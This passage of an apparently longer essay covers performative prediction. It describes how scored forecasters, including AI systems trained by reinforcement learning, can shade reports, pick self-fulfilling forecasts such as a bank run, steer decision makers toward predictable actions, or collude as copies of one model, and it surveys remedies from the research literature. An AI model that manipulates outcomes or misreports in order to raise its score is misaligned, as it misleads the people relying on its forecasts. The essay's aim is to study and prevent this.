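The last term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so all three are fixed points. Most depositors leave their money in the bank if they read 0.1 and hurry to withdraw it if they read 0.9. Either forecast is correct once printed, so honesty alone doesn't determine which one to print.

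### The score as a stake

For the geologist, let

f(r) = 0.3 + 0.2(r − 0.3)

so that raising her forecast by 0.1 raises the chance of oil by 0.02. The only fixed point is 0.3. If she cares about nothing except the quadratic score, she expects

1 − f(r)[1 − f(r)] − [r − f(r)]² = 0.76 + 0.28r − 0.6r²

The slope is 0.28 − 1.2r, which is zero when r is about 0.233. She therefore reports that value, and the chance of oil becomes about 0.287.

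| Report | Chance of oil afterwards | Score if the report matched that chance | Loss from the mismatch | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.7900 | 0 | 0.7900 |
| 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.7924 | 0.0006 | 0.7919 |
| 0.233 | 0.287 | 0.7955 | 0.0028 | 0.7927 |
| 0.200 | 0.280 | 0.7984 | 0.0064 | 0.7920 |
| 0 | 0.240 | 0.8176 | 0.0576 | 0.7600 |

The score gives the forecaster a stake in the outcome, even without a bonus or shares. A report of 0.3 scores 0.51 if there is oil and 0.91 if there is none, so she would rather the well were dry. Moving her report from 0.30 to 0.29 makes a dry well slightly more likely, which raises her expected score by about 0.0008. The mismatch between her report and the chance of oil lowers it by less than 0.0001.

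Unlike with the bonus, paying her more for accuracy does not help here, because her gain from influencing the well also comes through her score. Her influence also makes the well less likely to produce than if she had been honest. Someone with a long record of such forecasts could notice that wells produce 28.7% of the time after a report of 0.233 and correct for the difference. But if the investors made the same correction, they would respond differently to her reports, and f would change.

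Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, solves this case for any fixed point p and any slope α. While α is below one half, the best report is

r = p − α(1 − 2p)/(2 − 4α)

or the nearer end of the scale if this falls outside it. The figures below use p = 0.3.

| Slope of f | Best report | Chance afterwards | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.275 | 0.298 | 0.023 |
| 0.2 | 0.233 | 0.287 | 0.053 |
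| 0.3 | 0.150 | 0.255 | 0.105 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.060 | 0.060 |

The error shrinks again at high slopes because the actual probability moves almost all the way to the forecast. If a geologist with that much influence forecasts that the well is dry, the forecast will be nearly accurate because of that influence.

The problem is worse in the bank run example. With the f above and the quadratic score, reporting the fixed point 0.1 or 0.9 earns an expected score of 0.91, and reporting the fixed point 0.6 earns 0.76. The best report is not a fixed point. If the AI announces that a run is certain, the probability of a run becomes 0.946, and the expected score is also 0.946.

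A forecast's influence on the outcome can also push reports towards 0.5. Chan considers an election in which a confident forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home and so makes the race closer. Applying that model to a candidate whose chance would otherwise be 0.3 gives a fixed point of about 0.325. The forecaster reports 0.352, and the chance becomes 0.317. She avoids a more confident forecast because it would make the result harder to predict.

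### Why changing the scoring rule is not enough

For any smooth proper scoring rule, with G the expected honest score, an agent that reports r expects G(r) + G′(r)[f(r) − r]. Oesterheld and colleagues differentiate this and find that a best report strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

r − f(r) = f′(r)G′(r)/G″(r)

On the right, f′ is the agent's influence, and G′ is the agent's stake, the difference between what it receives if the event happens and if it doesn't. G″ measures how sharply the rule penalizes a mismatch. For the quadratic score, the right-hand side is f′(r)(r − ½). For the geologist, this is 0.2 × (−0.267), or −0.053.

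An honest report can be optimal only if the right-hand side is zero. This requires either that the influence is zero at the fixed point, or that the fixed point is where the agent has no stake in the outcome, which for the quadratic score is one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if f is drawn from a suitably smooth random distribution, the probability of either is zero. Optimal reports are therefore almost never fixed points, except possibly at 0 or 1.

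They also prove that every strictly proper rule fails in some world with a single fixed point, and that this point can be chosen anywhere between 0 and 1. The proof starts with a world where every forecast fulfils itself, so f(r) = r. Because G is strictly convex, some other forecast earns more than the chosen one. If the forecast's influence is weakened very slightly, so that only the chosen forecast is still a fixed point, scores also change only slightly. The other forecast therefore still earns more, although it no longer exactly matches the probability it produces.

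The same equation shows that if the slope of f never exceeds L in absolute value, the error is at most L times the largest value of |G′|/G″. This limit is L/2 for the quadratic score and about 0.22L for the logarithmic score. With L = 0.2, the limits are 0.10 and about 0.045.

When L is below 1, the distance from the report to the fixed point is at most the error divided by 1 − L. This bound becomes useless as L approaches 1. In one example, the only fixed point is 0.8. For reports below 0.8, the chance rises by 0.97 per unit increase in the report, and for reports above 0.8 it stays at 0.8. Under the quadratic score the best report is 0, which makes the chance 0.024. That report is nearly accurate, but it makes the event very unlikely, whereas a report of 0.8 would have made it likely.

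### A remedy for two outcomes, and its price

Since the error depends on G′/G″, one can try to choose a G that keeps this ratio small everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential curve, G(r) = e^(Kr)/K, for which the ratio is 1/K at every report. The error is then at most L/K, so increasing K can make it arbitrarily small.

With K = 20, the geologist reports 0.3125 and the chance of oil becomes 0.3025, so she is off by only 0.01. But the penalty for a small misreport at a probability of 0.75 is now about 22,000 times the penalty for an equal misreport at 0.25. An AI trained on such a score might learn to forecast well near 0.75 and badly near 0.25. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has the same defect. For a given amount of influence, the ratio between the largest and smallest penalties for equally small misreports grows exponentially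 as the permitted error shrinks.

A nearly honest forecaster still has an incentive to choose among fixed points. A forecaster who honestly reports r expects a score of G(r), and since G is convex, a fixed point between two others is never the best of the three. The exponential rule always favours the highest fixed point. In the bank example with a large K, the AI therefore prints a forecast close to 0.9 and causes the run. A mirror-image rule would favour 0.1, but the questioner has to know in advance which outcome to discourage.

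With three outcomes, no choice of rule can make the error arbitrarily small. A forecast is now a point in a triangle, and G is a curved surface above the triangle, with contour lines along which its height stays constant. The payments for any one report lie on the plane that touches the surface at that report, and this plane is level in the direction of the contour. A gap in that direction between the report and the true chances therefore hardly affects the forecaster's expected payment. If shifting the report along the contour moves the true chances toward higher values of G, the forecaster gains from that move and loses almost nothing from the gap.

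Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly convex surface over the triangle has a contour with a fairly straight stretch where this can happen. For small L, their proof shows only that an error of about 0.013L is unavoidable, so no rule can be arbitrarily precise, but rules much better than the quadratic score may still exist.

Chan proposes paying for something other than the outcome. Suppose an auditor sometimes discovers misreports, and the geologist expects a fine of 5(r − 0.3)². Under the quadratic score she then reports 0.293 instead of 0.233, but no finite fine brings her to 0.3. With a constant payment and the same fine, she reports exactly 0.3, because she no longer has a stake in the well. This works only if the auditor can tell how far a report is from the honest probability, and that probability is often what the questioner wanted to find out.

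### How large the errors are in simulation

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes with the quadratic score. They generated 1,000 random worlds in which the outcomes' chances depended linearly on the forecast, and found the best report in 948 of them. They stopped the other 52 calculations because each took longer than two minutes.

The error is the square root of the summed squared differences between the reported and actual probabilities. It averaged 0.100, roughly the result of overstating one outcome's probability by 0.07 and understating another's by the same amount. The middle half of the errors lay between 0.042 and 0.138. Reports were on average 0.152 from the fixed point. Errors were larger where the forecast had more influence (a correlation of 0.31) and where the fixed point was further from equal probabilities for all outcomes (0.41), as expected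 if the stake matters as well as the influence.

These worlds were random, and most gave the forecaster far more influence than a geologist or a newspaper is likely to have. The average of 0.100 shows that large errors don't require a specially constructed example, but it is not an estimate for any real forecaster.

### Learning without exploiting the influence

A forecaster reaches 0.233 only if it accounts for how its report changes the chance. Many learning methods instead treat the chance as fixed and adjust the report to match it, and the chance then changes in response to the new report.

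Repeated retraining does this directly. The geologist's assistant fits a model to the results of the last round of forecasts, publishes the new forecast, and repeats. Each new report is the chance that the previous report produced. The reports start at 0.233, then go to 0.287, 0.297 and 0.299, approaching 0.3. For the bank, retraining from 0.3 gives 0.246, 0.195, 0.155 and eventually 0.1, while any start above 0.6 leads to 0.9. The method ends at an honest forecast, but the starting point determines which one.

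Retraining can also fail to settle. If f(r) = 1 − r, a report of 0.3 leads to 0.7, which leads back to 0.3. The forecaster can avoid this cycle by moving its report only slightly after each outcome x, in the direction that would have improved the score for that x. For the quadratic score, this direction is 2(x − r). Its average is 2[f(r) − r], which is zero only at a fixed point. In this example, small enough steps bring the report to about one half. Oesterheld and colleagues describe the method as putting a "stop-gradient" in front of f, meaning that the calculation uses the current value of f(r) but ignores how f(r) would change with r.

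Ordinary gradient training on observed outcomes works this way, but reinforcement learning generally does not. A policy-gradient method tries various reports and makes the ones that scored well more frequent, and those scores include the effects of each report on the world. In the geologist's case it would move towards 0.233. A method that learns the average score of each possible report and picks the report with the highest average would do the same. An engineer could also reintroduce the incentive by accident, by testing many learning algorithms and keeping the one with the highest total score. This search favours algorithms that exploit their influence, even if each algorithm updates with a stop-gradient.

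The distinction reappears in the theory of regret, which measures how much better a forecaster could have done. One version compares the forecaster's score with what a rival who knew the chances, but not the outcomes, would have scored on the same outcomes. Reporting 0.3 then has no regret, and reporting 0.233 has a regret of about 0.0028 per round. Oesterheld and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that average regret of this kind vanishes exactly when the average forecasting error does. The forecasts need not converge, since they could move back and forth between fixed points. If the rival's forecasts can instead change the outcomes, reporting 0.3 has a regret of about 0.0027 per round, and reporting 0.233 has none.

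Dividing the influence among many forecasters also helps. Oesterheld and colleagues model a prediction market as a weighted average of traders' forecasts, with each trader paid by a proper score. Each trader's error is proportional to that trader's weight. If 100 equally weighted traders replace the geologist, each reports about 0.2995. One very large trader could still pull the market price away from the truth. The small traders' forecasts would then be more accurate than the price.

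These results cover only what each method rewards. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that a trained system may have learned a different objective from the one used in training, so the results don't guarantee what it will do in new situations. A fixed point can also be harmful, as in the bank example. Some earlier proposals therefore avoid the forecast's influence by asking an AI what would happen if nobody read its answer.

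### Sentences about their own price

Some statements have no fixed point. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm called a logical inductor that gives mathematical sentences probabilities before anyone has proved or disproved them. It works like a market, setting a price between 0 and 1 for each sentence each day, and a sentence pays 1 if it turns out to be true. By definition, no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from a logical inductor while risking only a limited amount.

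A sentence can refer to the inductor's own prices. For example, a series could contain one sentence for each day n, which is true exactly if its own price that day is below 0.3. Then f(p) is 1 for prices p below 0.3 and 0 for all others. Because f jumps from 1 to 0 without meeting the diagonal f(p) = p, no price is self-consistent.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of such sentences converge to 0.3. If the prices stayed clearly below 0.3, the sentences would all be true, and a trader could profit every time by buying them. If the prices stayed clearly above 0.3, the sentences would all be false, and a trader could profit by selling them. Traders' orders in this market must vary continuously with the price, so nobody can buy heavily just below 0.3 and sell heavily just above it, and the opportunity to profit disappears as the prices approach 0.3.

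The condition constrains the prices of self-fulfilling sentences less. If a sentence is true exactly when its price is above one half, traders have nothing to gain at a price near 1 or at a price near 0. By this reasoning, the absence of profitable trades doesn't determine which of the two prices the inductor will reach.

### Credences that act without a report

A credence can also affect the chance of what it predicts through the person who holds it, even if she tells nobody, whereas in the geologist and bank examples somebody had to read the forecast. In *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, Carr imagines a yoga student whose perfectly reliable teacher tells her that only self-doubt can stop her from doing a handstand. Her chance of success will equal her credence that she will succeed. So f(q) = q, and every credence is a fixed point.

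Suppose the student's prior gives success a probability of 0.5 given that the teacher's statement is true. If she conditions on the statement, she adopts a credence of 0.5. Epistemic decision theory treats adopting a credence as if it were an act and ranks credences by their expected accuracy. Under the quadratic score, her options compare as follows.

| Credence in success | Chance of success if she holds it | Expected accuracy, judged by that chance | Expected accuracy, judged by the prior of 0.5 |
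|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

Causal epistemic decision theory evaluates a credence by the effects of holding it. The evidential version uses the probability of each outcome given that she holds the credence. Here her credence both causes her success and is evidence of it, so both versions use the third column. Under both, she should be certain that she will succeed or certain that she will fail, rather than have the 0.5 credence that conditioning requires.

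This seems to contradict a theorem by Hilary Greaves and David Wallace. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, planning to update by conditioning maximises expected accuracy under any strictly proper measure. Carr points out that the theorem relies on the calculation in the last column. That calculation evaluates a credence of 1 partly by how accurate it would be if the handstand failed, even though the handstand can't fail if she holds that credence.

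The causal and evidential versions can recommend different reports when a credence or report is a sign of the outcome but not a cause of it. Suppose the oil company predicted the geologist's report last month, using a very good model of her, and set the drilling budget accordingly. The function f is the same as before, but her report can no longer affect the outcome. An evidential reasoner still reports 0.233, because the well is less likely to produce if she is someone who reports that. A causal reasoner treats the chance as settled and reports whatever she thinks it is. The only report she would not revise after noticing herself making it is 0.3. Oesterheld and colleagues connect causal reasoning to fixed points in this way, and cite a deliberative version of causal theory that Greaves discussed in *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013).

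### Should belief aim at accuracy?

According to Carr, Greaves accepts that the agent in a similar self-fulfilling case should be certain one way or the other, because only credences of 0 and 1 guarantee a perfect match with the truth. Carr thinks the student may reasonably hold 0.5. The student may have learned from experience that she tends to be unsure in such situations. The teacher's statement also favours neither success nor failure, and it would be strange if the same evidence supported credences of 0 and 1 but nothing in between.

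In *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013), Michael Caie argues from the pursuit of accuracy that rationality can require credences that violate the laws of probability. In Carr's version of the argument, the handstand succeeds exactly if the student's credence in success is 0.5 or less. Her most accurate option is a credence of 0.5 in success and 0 in failure. She then succeeds, and the two credences score 0.75 and 1, for a total of 1.75. If her credences have to add up to 1, her best option is 0.5 in each, which scores only 1.5.

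James Joyce replied in a 2013 conference talk, which Carr reports, that one can recommend bringing about a state of mind and still judge that state irrational. He compared it to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if it predicted that a person would leave behind a smaller, visible prize. Causal decision theory says to take both prizes, because the contents of the box are already settled. Yet it would recommend swallowing, before the prediction, a pill that makes one leave the small prize. Similarly, the student might benefit from acquiring the credences 0.5 and 0, but those credences would still be defective. If we hold fixed whether the handstand succeeds, credences of 0.75 and 0.25 are more accurate either way.

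Carr objects that this reply does not carry over to the original handstand. Once the student is certain she will succeed, her belief is coherent and true, so there is nothing wrong with holding it. Any fault must lie in how she reached it, by ignoring what conditioning required. Anyone who accepts Joyce's distinction would then have to both recommend and condemn the same change of mind. Carr would keep conditioning and give up the idea that rational belief aims at accuracy. But then the usual justification for conditioning, that it gets people closer to the truth, no longer works in these cases.

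Another of Greaves's examples makes that drawback seem acceptable. Emily sees a child playing in front of her, and ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence in the visible child is 0, they will all come out. If it is 1, each has a one-in-two chance of coming out. Suppose Emily's credences about the ten match their chances. If she believes what she sees, she scores 1 for the visible child and 0.75 for each of the others, a total of 8.5. If she denies it, she scores 0 for the visible child but 1 for each of the others, a total of 10. On a theory that ranks credences by the accuracy they bring about, she should therefore disbelieve what she sees.

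Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein respond in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (2019) that an act is good if it changes the world for the better, while a belief is good if it fits the world as it is. They conclude that we should compare credences while holding the world fixed, even if adopting one of them would change it. Emily should therefore believe that the child she sees is there, because believing this is more accurate than denying it, whatever the other children do.

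This gives a reason for ignoring a belief's effects, which Carr says the usual accuracy arguments lack. But the reason depends on a view about what beliefs are for, and someone who only wanted to be as close to the truth as possible could reject that view and take Emily's bargain. It also doesn't answer the student's question. Once she holds any credence in the handstand, her chance of success equals it, so by her own lights no other credence would fit the world better, and only her prior singles out 0.5.

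## Forecasts that decide which action is taken

An oil company can afford one well and asks the geologist about two sites. On the evidence, site A has a 0.6 chance of oil and site B has a 0.1 chance, and her credences match the evidence. The company will drill wherever she reports the higher chance, and it will pay her the quadratic score for her forecast about that site. Nobody will find out whether the other site has oil.

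If she reports truthfully, the company drills A, and she expects a score of 1 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.76. If she instead reports 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B, the company drills B, where her forecast is accurate, and she expects 0.91. The lie raises her expected score by 0.15 and cuts the company's chance of oil from 0.6 to 0.1. It also can't be detected from her record, because one in ten of the wells she rates at 0.1 will produce.

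The expected honest score is lowest at a credence of one half, so a scored forecaster does best on questions whose answers are nearly certain. This did no harm when someone else chose the question, but here her reports determine which site is drilled, and she prefers the more predictable one. Sometimes the company's interests coincide with hers. If A had a 0.95 chance of oil, her expected score there would be about 0.95, and she would want the company to drill at A. She gains by steering the company away from the better site when that site is also the harder one to predict.

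### Why a different score does not help

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that the problem extends beyond the quadratic score. As Hudson (2025) presents their result in *Joint Scoring Rules*, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that a decision maker who always takes the action with the best forecast ends up with the best action. For a yes-or-no event, such a rule gives an honest forecaster the same expected score G at probabilities q and 1 − q. Because G is strictly convex, it is lowest at one half. The forecaster will therefore lie to steer the company away from a site with an even chance of oil and towards one with a chance of 0.25, the two probabilities in Othman and Sandholm's own example. Under the logarithmic score, honesty earns an expected −0.69 and the lie earns −0.56.

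Forecasters in a market face a slightly different temptation, which is to steer the decision towards the action whose market forecast is most wrong. Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999, with one market for each possible action and all bets cancelled except those on the action taken. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind power. The current market forecasts are a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and a 2/5 chance for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks that solar's chance is only 1/3. Each trader earns the amount by which her forecast improves on the previous forecast's score. If she corrects only the solar forecast, the company picks wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she also reports that wind has no chance, the company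 picks solar, and she expects to gain 2/9 from her correction. The company then makes the investment that she believes is worse.

### Choosing at random

The lie about site A works because nobody will drill there after hearing it. Chen and others therefore proposed that the decision maker sometimes take the less attractive action and scale up the score when it does. Suppose the company drills the site with the higher report 95% of the time and the other site 5% of the time, and divides the score by the probability of the choice it made. When it drills the site with the lower report, it multiplies the score for that forecast by twenty.

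The probabilities cancel, so on average the geologist earns her full score on A plus her full score on B. If she is truthful, the total is 0.76 + 0.91 = 1.67. Reporting 0.05 for A lowers that total by 0.55², or about 0.30, and she gains nothing by changing which site the company probably drills. Without the division, she would do better by lying, because the same random choice would earn her 0.77 for the truth and about 0.89 for the best lie.

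Chen and colleagues show that a forecaster has a strict incentive to be honest about every action only if every action has a positive probability of being taken. In this example the loss is modest, since the company's chance of oil falls from 0.6 to 0.575. But a hospital cannot promise to withhold a treatment from one patient in twenty to keep its forecaster honest. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose, and that a system trained this way needs enormous amounts of data if the bad actions are very rare. Rarer actions also require larger payments when they are taken. If the company took an action one time in a thousand, it would have to multiply the score by a thousand. The proof assumes that the forecaster maximizes its expected payment, which a risk-averse forecaster would not do.

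The method can still suit settings where mistakes do little harm. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, used such scores in simulations with several learning agents that had different information. The agents learned to solve a bandit problem, a task that reveals only the result of the chosen option.

### Paying for the result

The other classic remedy is to give the forecaster a stake in the outcome. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed in 2020 that a decision maker can get the best action by paying the expert in proportion to the decision maker's own utility. If the company pays the geologist 1 for oil and nothing for a dry well, she expects 0.6 from A and 0.1 from B, so she will make sure the company drills A.

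This method rewards her for good advice, even if her forecast is inaccurate. She earns the same 0.6 whether she reports 0.6 or 0.99 for A, as long as A ranks first, so the company learns where to drill but little about its chances of success. The company must also be able to put a number on what it wants, which is easy for oil. Hudson objects that this is hard in general, and that the method can fail if the outcome changes what the decision maker wants or is able to report.

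Chen and colleagues ask a single expert to name an action instead of giving a forecast. They prove that a payment can make the expert name the decision maker's favourite action exactly when a convex function of the outcome probabilities can represent the decision maker's preferences. Anyone who maximises an expected value meets this condition, but a promoter who wants the most evenly matched boxers does not. The promoter prefers a win probability of 0.5 to both 0.1 and 0.9, and no convex function is higher at 0.5 than at both of those values.

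### Forecasts that name the action

The geologist gave the company a separate forecast for each site. Such forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if a particular action is taken, are called conditional forecasts. They remove one difficulty of forecasts that influence events, which *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates with an epidemic. Policy makers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above one half. Distancing prevents the infections, and without it they are certain. A forecast that gives only one probability is then always wrong, because few infections follow if it is above one half and many follow otherwise. In the terms of the previous section, there is no fixed point.

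Two conditional forecasts can both be right. For example, a forecaster might say that many infections are certain without distancing and impossible with it. If policy makers then impose distancing and few people fall ill, both forecasts are true.

This works because the forecast affects infections only through the decision. Once we know whether there is distancing, the forecast gives us no further information about infections, and Boeken and colleagues then say that the decision separates the forecast from the outcome. They prove that if we know only which variables can influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if there is separation. For the geologist whose hopeful forecasts brought in money for deeper drilling, the condition "if you drill at A" would not be enough, since the forecast would still affect the depth, but "if you drill at A to 3,000 metres"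 might be.

Where separation holds, a model can learn the chances under each action from past cases, and its own forecasts don't change those chances. This helps a forecaster who wants to be right, but it doesn't stop one who wants a high score from lying about site A, even though the action perfectly separates her forecast from the oil.

Hudson's example of an intensive care unit shows how both single and conditional forecasts can fail. The unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the care and 20% with it. If the unit asks for a single forecast, the forecaster maximises its score by reporting exactly 70%, which is just low enough to prevent the care, so most of these patients die. If the unit asks for conditional forecasts, the forecaster does best by reporting 90% without the care and something above 90%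 with it. The care then looks useless, so the patients again don't get it. Under the quadratic rule, this false pair scores 0.91 on average, while the true pair scores 0.84.

In these cases the forecast for the action taken was still accurate, but it may not be if the decision maker follows another rule. Suppose the company prefers B because it is cheaper, and drills there whenever the reported chance for B is at least 0.2. If the geologist reports truthfully, the company drills at A and she expects 0.76. If she reports 0.2 for B, she loses only 0.01 for inaccuracy and expects 0.90. This rule is invented for the example, but Boeken and colleagues prove a similar general result, that unless we know something about how the decision responds to the forecast, ordinary proper scores cannot guarantee an accurate forecast even for the action taken.

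### Two repairs

Boeken and colleagues' first solution assumes that the decision maker always takes the action with the highest expected utility according to the forecast. They pay the forecaster the decision maker's utility plus a small proper score. The utility leads her to make a forecast that gets the best action chosen, and the score leads her to report the probabilities of that action's outcomes truthfully.

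For the two sites, a payment of 1 for oil on top of the ordinary quadratic score is enough. A direct calculation gives her expected payment when she reports truthfully about the site the company drills:

q + 1 − q(1 − q) = 1 + q²

This is 1.36 for A and 1.01 for B. Unlike the bowl-shaped curve of the score alone, it keeps rising as the chance of oil goes from 0 to 1, so she always prefers the site where oil is more likely. Reporting 0.9 for A would lower it by 0.09. A stake in the event can distort a report, but here it gives her a reason to report truthfully.

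With more than two outcomes, the score can lead a forecaster to favour a predictable action over a better one. Suppose one project pays 1 or nothing with equal chances, and another pays 0.49 for certain. The second is worth slightly less on average but is perfectly predictable, so a forecaster who gets much of her pay from the score will steer the decision maker towards it. The theorem therefore requires the whole score to be worth less than the smallest gap in expected utility between any two actions. The decision maker must know a lower limit for that gap, and if the gap is tiny, the incentive for accuracy will be tiny too.

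Their second solution removes the reward for predictability from the score. The company wants to charge only for the error in the report, (r − q)², and not for the unpredictability of the event, q(1 − q). It cannot calculate (r − q)² without knowing q, but it can estimate it from repeated outcomes. If it drills two wells at the chosen site, with results x₁ and x₂, the estimate that Boeken and colleagues give reduces to a charge of

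(x₁ − r)(x₂ − r)

If the wells are independent and each has chance q of producing, this averages exactly (q − r)². With a truthful report about A, the geologist loses 0.16 if both wells produce, loses 0.36 if neither does, and gains 0.24 if only one does, which averages to zero. A truthful report about B also averages zero, so the geologist gains nothing by steering.

The same charge would correct the geologist who shaded her report to 0.233 because it influenced the well. If her forecast affected both wells equally, the charge would be zero only at the fixed point of 0.3. The auditor in Chan's proposal had to know the honest probability to fine her, whereas here a second well supplies that information on average. But many events, such as elections, happen only once, so there is no second case to use. And although she no longer gains from lying about A, she doesn't lose from it either, because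 the company still never drills there.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson removes the reward for predictability by comparing forecasters with each other instead of comparing wells. Two geologists each report on both sites. Each receives her own score on the drilled site minus the other's score, so their payments add up to zero. With more than two geologists, each receives her score minus the average of the others' scores. The company believes the more favourable report for each site and drills the site that then looks best.

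The table gives the expected payments with the quadratic score, if both geologists know the true chances.

| First geologist reports | Second geologist reports | Site drilled | First geologist's payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.6, B 0.1 | A 0.6, B 0.1 | A | 0 |
| A 0.05, B 0.1 | A 0.6, B 0.1 | A | −0.30 |
| A 0.05, B 0.1 | A 0.05, B 0.1 | B | 0 |
| A 0.6, B 0.1 | A 0.05, B 0.1 | A | 0.30 |
| A 0.6, B 0.7 | A 0.6, B 0.1 | B | −0.36 |

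Moving the drill to B raises both scores by 0.15, so subtracting one score from the other cancels the increase. This leaves only the difference in accuracy, which each geologist maximises by telling the truth about whichever site the company drills.

Because the company believes the higher report for each site, a geologist can gain by changing her report when both are lying in the same way. If both understate site A's chances, either can report 0.6 for it, send the drill there and collect 0.30 from the other. If both exaggerate B's chances, either can tell the truth about B and profit from the other's error, since the other's exaggeration still sends the drill there. Neither pair of lies is therefore an equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing her reports alone. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best action and receives truthful forecasts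 about it. Among rules that treat outcomes alike, only this zero-sum kind of scoring can achieve that.

Reports about the other site need not be truthful, but large lies about it are risky if that site is nearly as good. Suppose B's true chance were 0.5 and the first geologist reported 0.05 for it. The second could report 0.61, bring the drill to B, and win about 0.19, because her error would be much smaller. If the first geologist reported between 0.4 and 0.6 for B, the second could not gain this way. A company that wants truthful forecasts about several options can also choose among them at random. It can leave out options it would never accept, which the scheme of Chen and colleagues does not allow.

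The method can handle a long list of actions, because the decision maker can repeatedly split the list in two and ask which half leads to the better result. Ten comparisons are enough for a thousand sites. The list may need to be long, because the forecaster can again steer the decision if the actions are vague. In Hudson's example, a diner who asks only about restaurants leaves the forecaster free to influence the choice of meal.

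### What the forecasters must share

The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Suppose the second geologist knows nothing and reports 0.5 for both sites, which always earns her 0.75, and the company averages the two reports. (Hudson proves that averaging also works for two equally informed forecasters, if the decision maker's preferences satisfy a standard condition.) The first geologist now expects 0.01 from A if she is truthful. If she reports 0.05 for A instead, its average falls below B's, the company drills at B, and she expects 0.16. She keeps the whole gain of 0.15 from steering because the second geologist's score, which is subtracted from hers, is the same at either site. Hudson leaves open whether the result can hold when forecasters have private information, and considers the assumption less worrying when both forecasts come from copies of one model.

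Forecasters cannot increase their joint payment by colluding, because it is zero whatever they report. Hudson finds that coalitions can even help when a company averages the reports of three or more forecasters. One honest forecaster may be unable to get a site chosen when the others have understated its prospects, but a group acting together can do so and profit from it. Collusion is more of a problem when forecasters share an interest outside the payments. In the third row of the table, both geologists lie and each expects the same payment as for honesty. If a landowner at B offers them both a small bribe, only the 0.30 that each would earn by betraying the other can prevent the lie, and copies of a single model might not betray each other.

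Hudson tested the idea with small neural networks. Each task had eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation, and another network with random weights set the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker chose actions at random, favouring those with higher expected utility according to the forecasts. The ordinary training calculation included each forecast's effect on the decision, so it directly rewarded steering. Hudson compared this with two zero-sum versions. One scored the model against a frozen copy that made identical forecasts. The other switched off random parts of the model to produce two slightly different forecasts and scored them against each other.

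With ordinary training, the model became very accurate about the actions it steered towards, but its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's utility stopped improving. The errors reinforced themselves, because a bad forecast for an action gave the model more incentive to steer the decision maker away from it. With both zero-sum versions, accuracy and utility kept rising. In a second experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to steer. Scoring it against a frozen copy worked about as well as removing the effect on the decision from the calculation. The version with two different forecasts reduced the steering faster and further, and its advantage over removing the effect was statistically significant.

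These experiments are an easy test of the theory in one respect, because the decision maker gave every action some chance of being chosen. Any forecast could therefore be checked, whereas the theorem's main achievement is to allow a choice without randomness. Hudson repeated the experiments with a decision maker who chose only among the better half of the actions, and reports no major change. The slightly different forecasts came from one model with the same training, which is a milder disagreement than one between two experts who have read different surveys.

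### Questions about one's own choice

Sometimes the forecaster takes the action herself and is then asked how confident she is in it. Suppose a student answers a question with four options, to which she assigns credences of 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0. She earns 0.5 for a correct answer, plus a quadratic score for the probability she reports that her answer is correct. If she chooses the most likely option and reports truthfully, her expected reward is 0.20 + 0.76 = 0.96. If she chooses the option she knows is wrong and truthfully reports a probability of 0, she earns 1. Scoring her confidence therefore gives her a reason to choose a wrong answer, even though she reports truthfully in both cases. Developers who train language models to state their confidence have to guard against the same incentive.

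Pęski and Stewart (2026), in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, work out which questions about a choice someone can pay for without changing the choice. For a plain multiple-choice question, "was I right?" is one of them, if the payment takes another form. The student states a probability r, and a computer draws a number z between 0 and 1 at random. If z is no higher than r, she wins a prize if her answer was right. If z is higher, she wins the prize with probability z. Economists call this the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism. A truthful report gives her a chance of winning of

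(1 + q²)/2

which is half of what the geologist expected from the score plus a payment for oil. It rises with q, so the student now has two reasons to choose the likeliest option. Her chance of the prize is 0.58 with that option and 0.50 with the one that is certainly wrong.

This agreement no longer holds when answers can earn partial credit. Suppose the geologist has to say which of five rock layers holds the oil, and earns 1 for the right layer and 0.5 for a layer directly above or below it. Her credences in layers 1 to 5 are 0.40, 0, 0.19, 0.22 and 0.19. In the table, the payment for confidence uses the mechanism just described, with a prize worth 1.

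| | Guess layer 1 | Guess layer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payment for the guess | 0.400 | 0.410 |
| Chance of being exactly right | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Total if she also earns money on "was I right?" | 0.980 | 0.934 |
| Expected shortfall from the best possible guess | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Total if she also earns money on the shortfall question | 0.980 | 0.994 |

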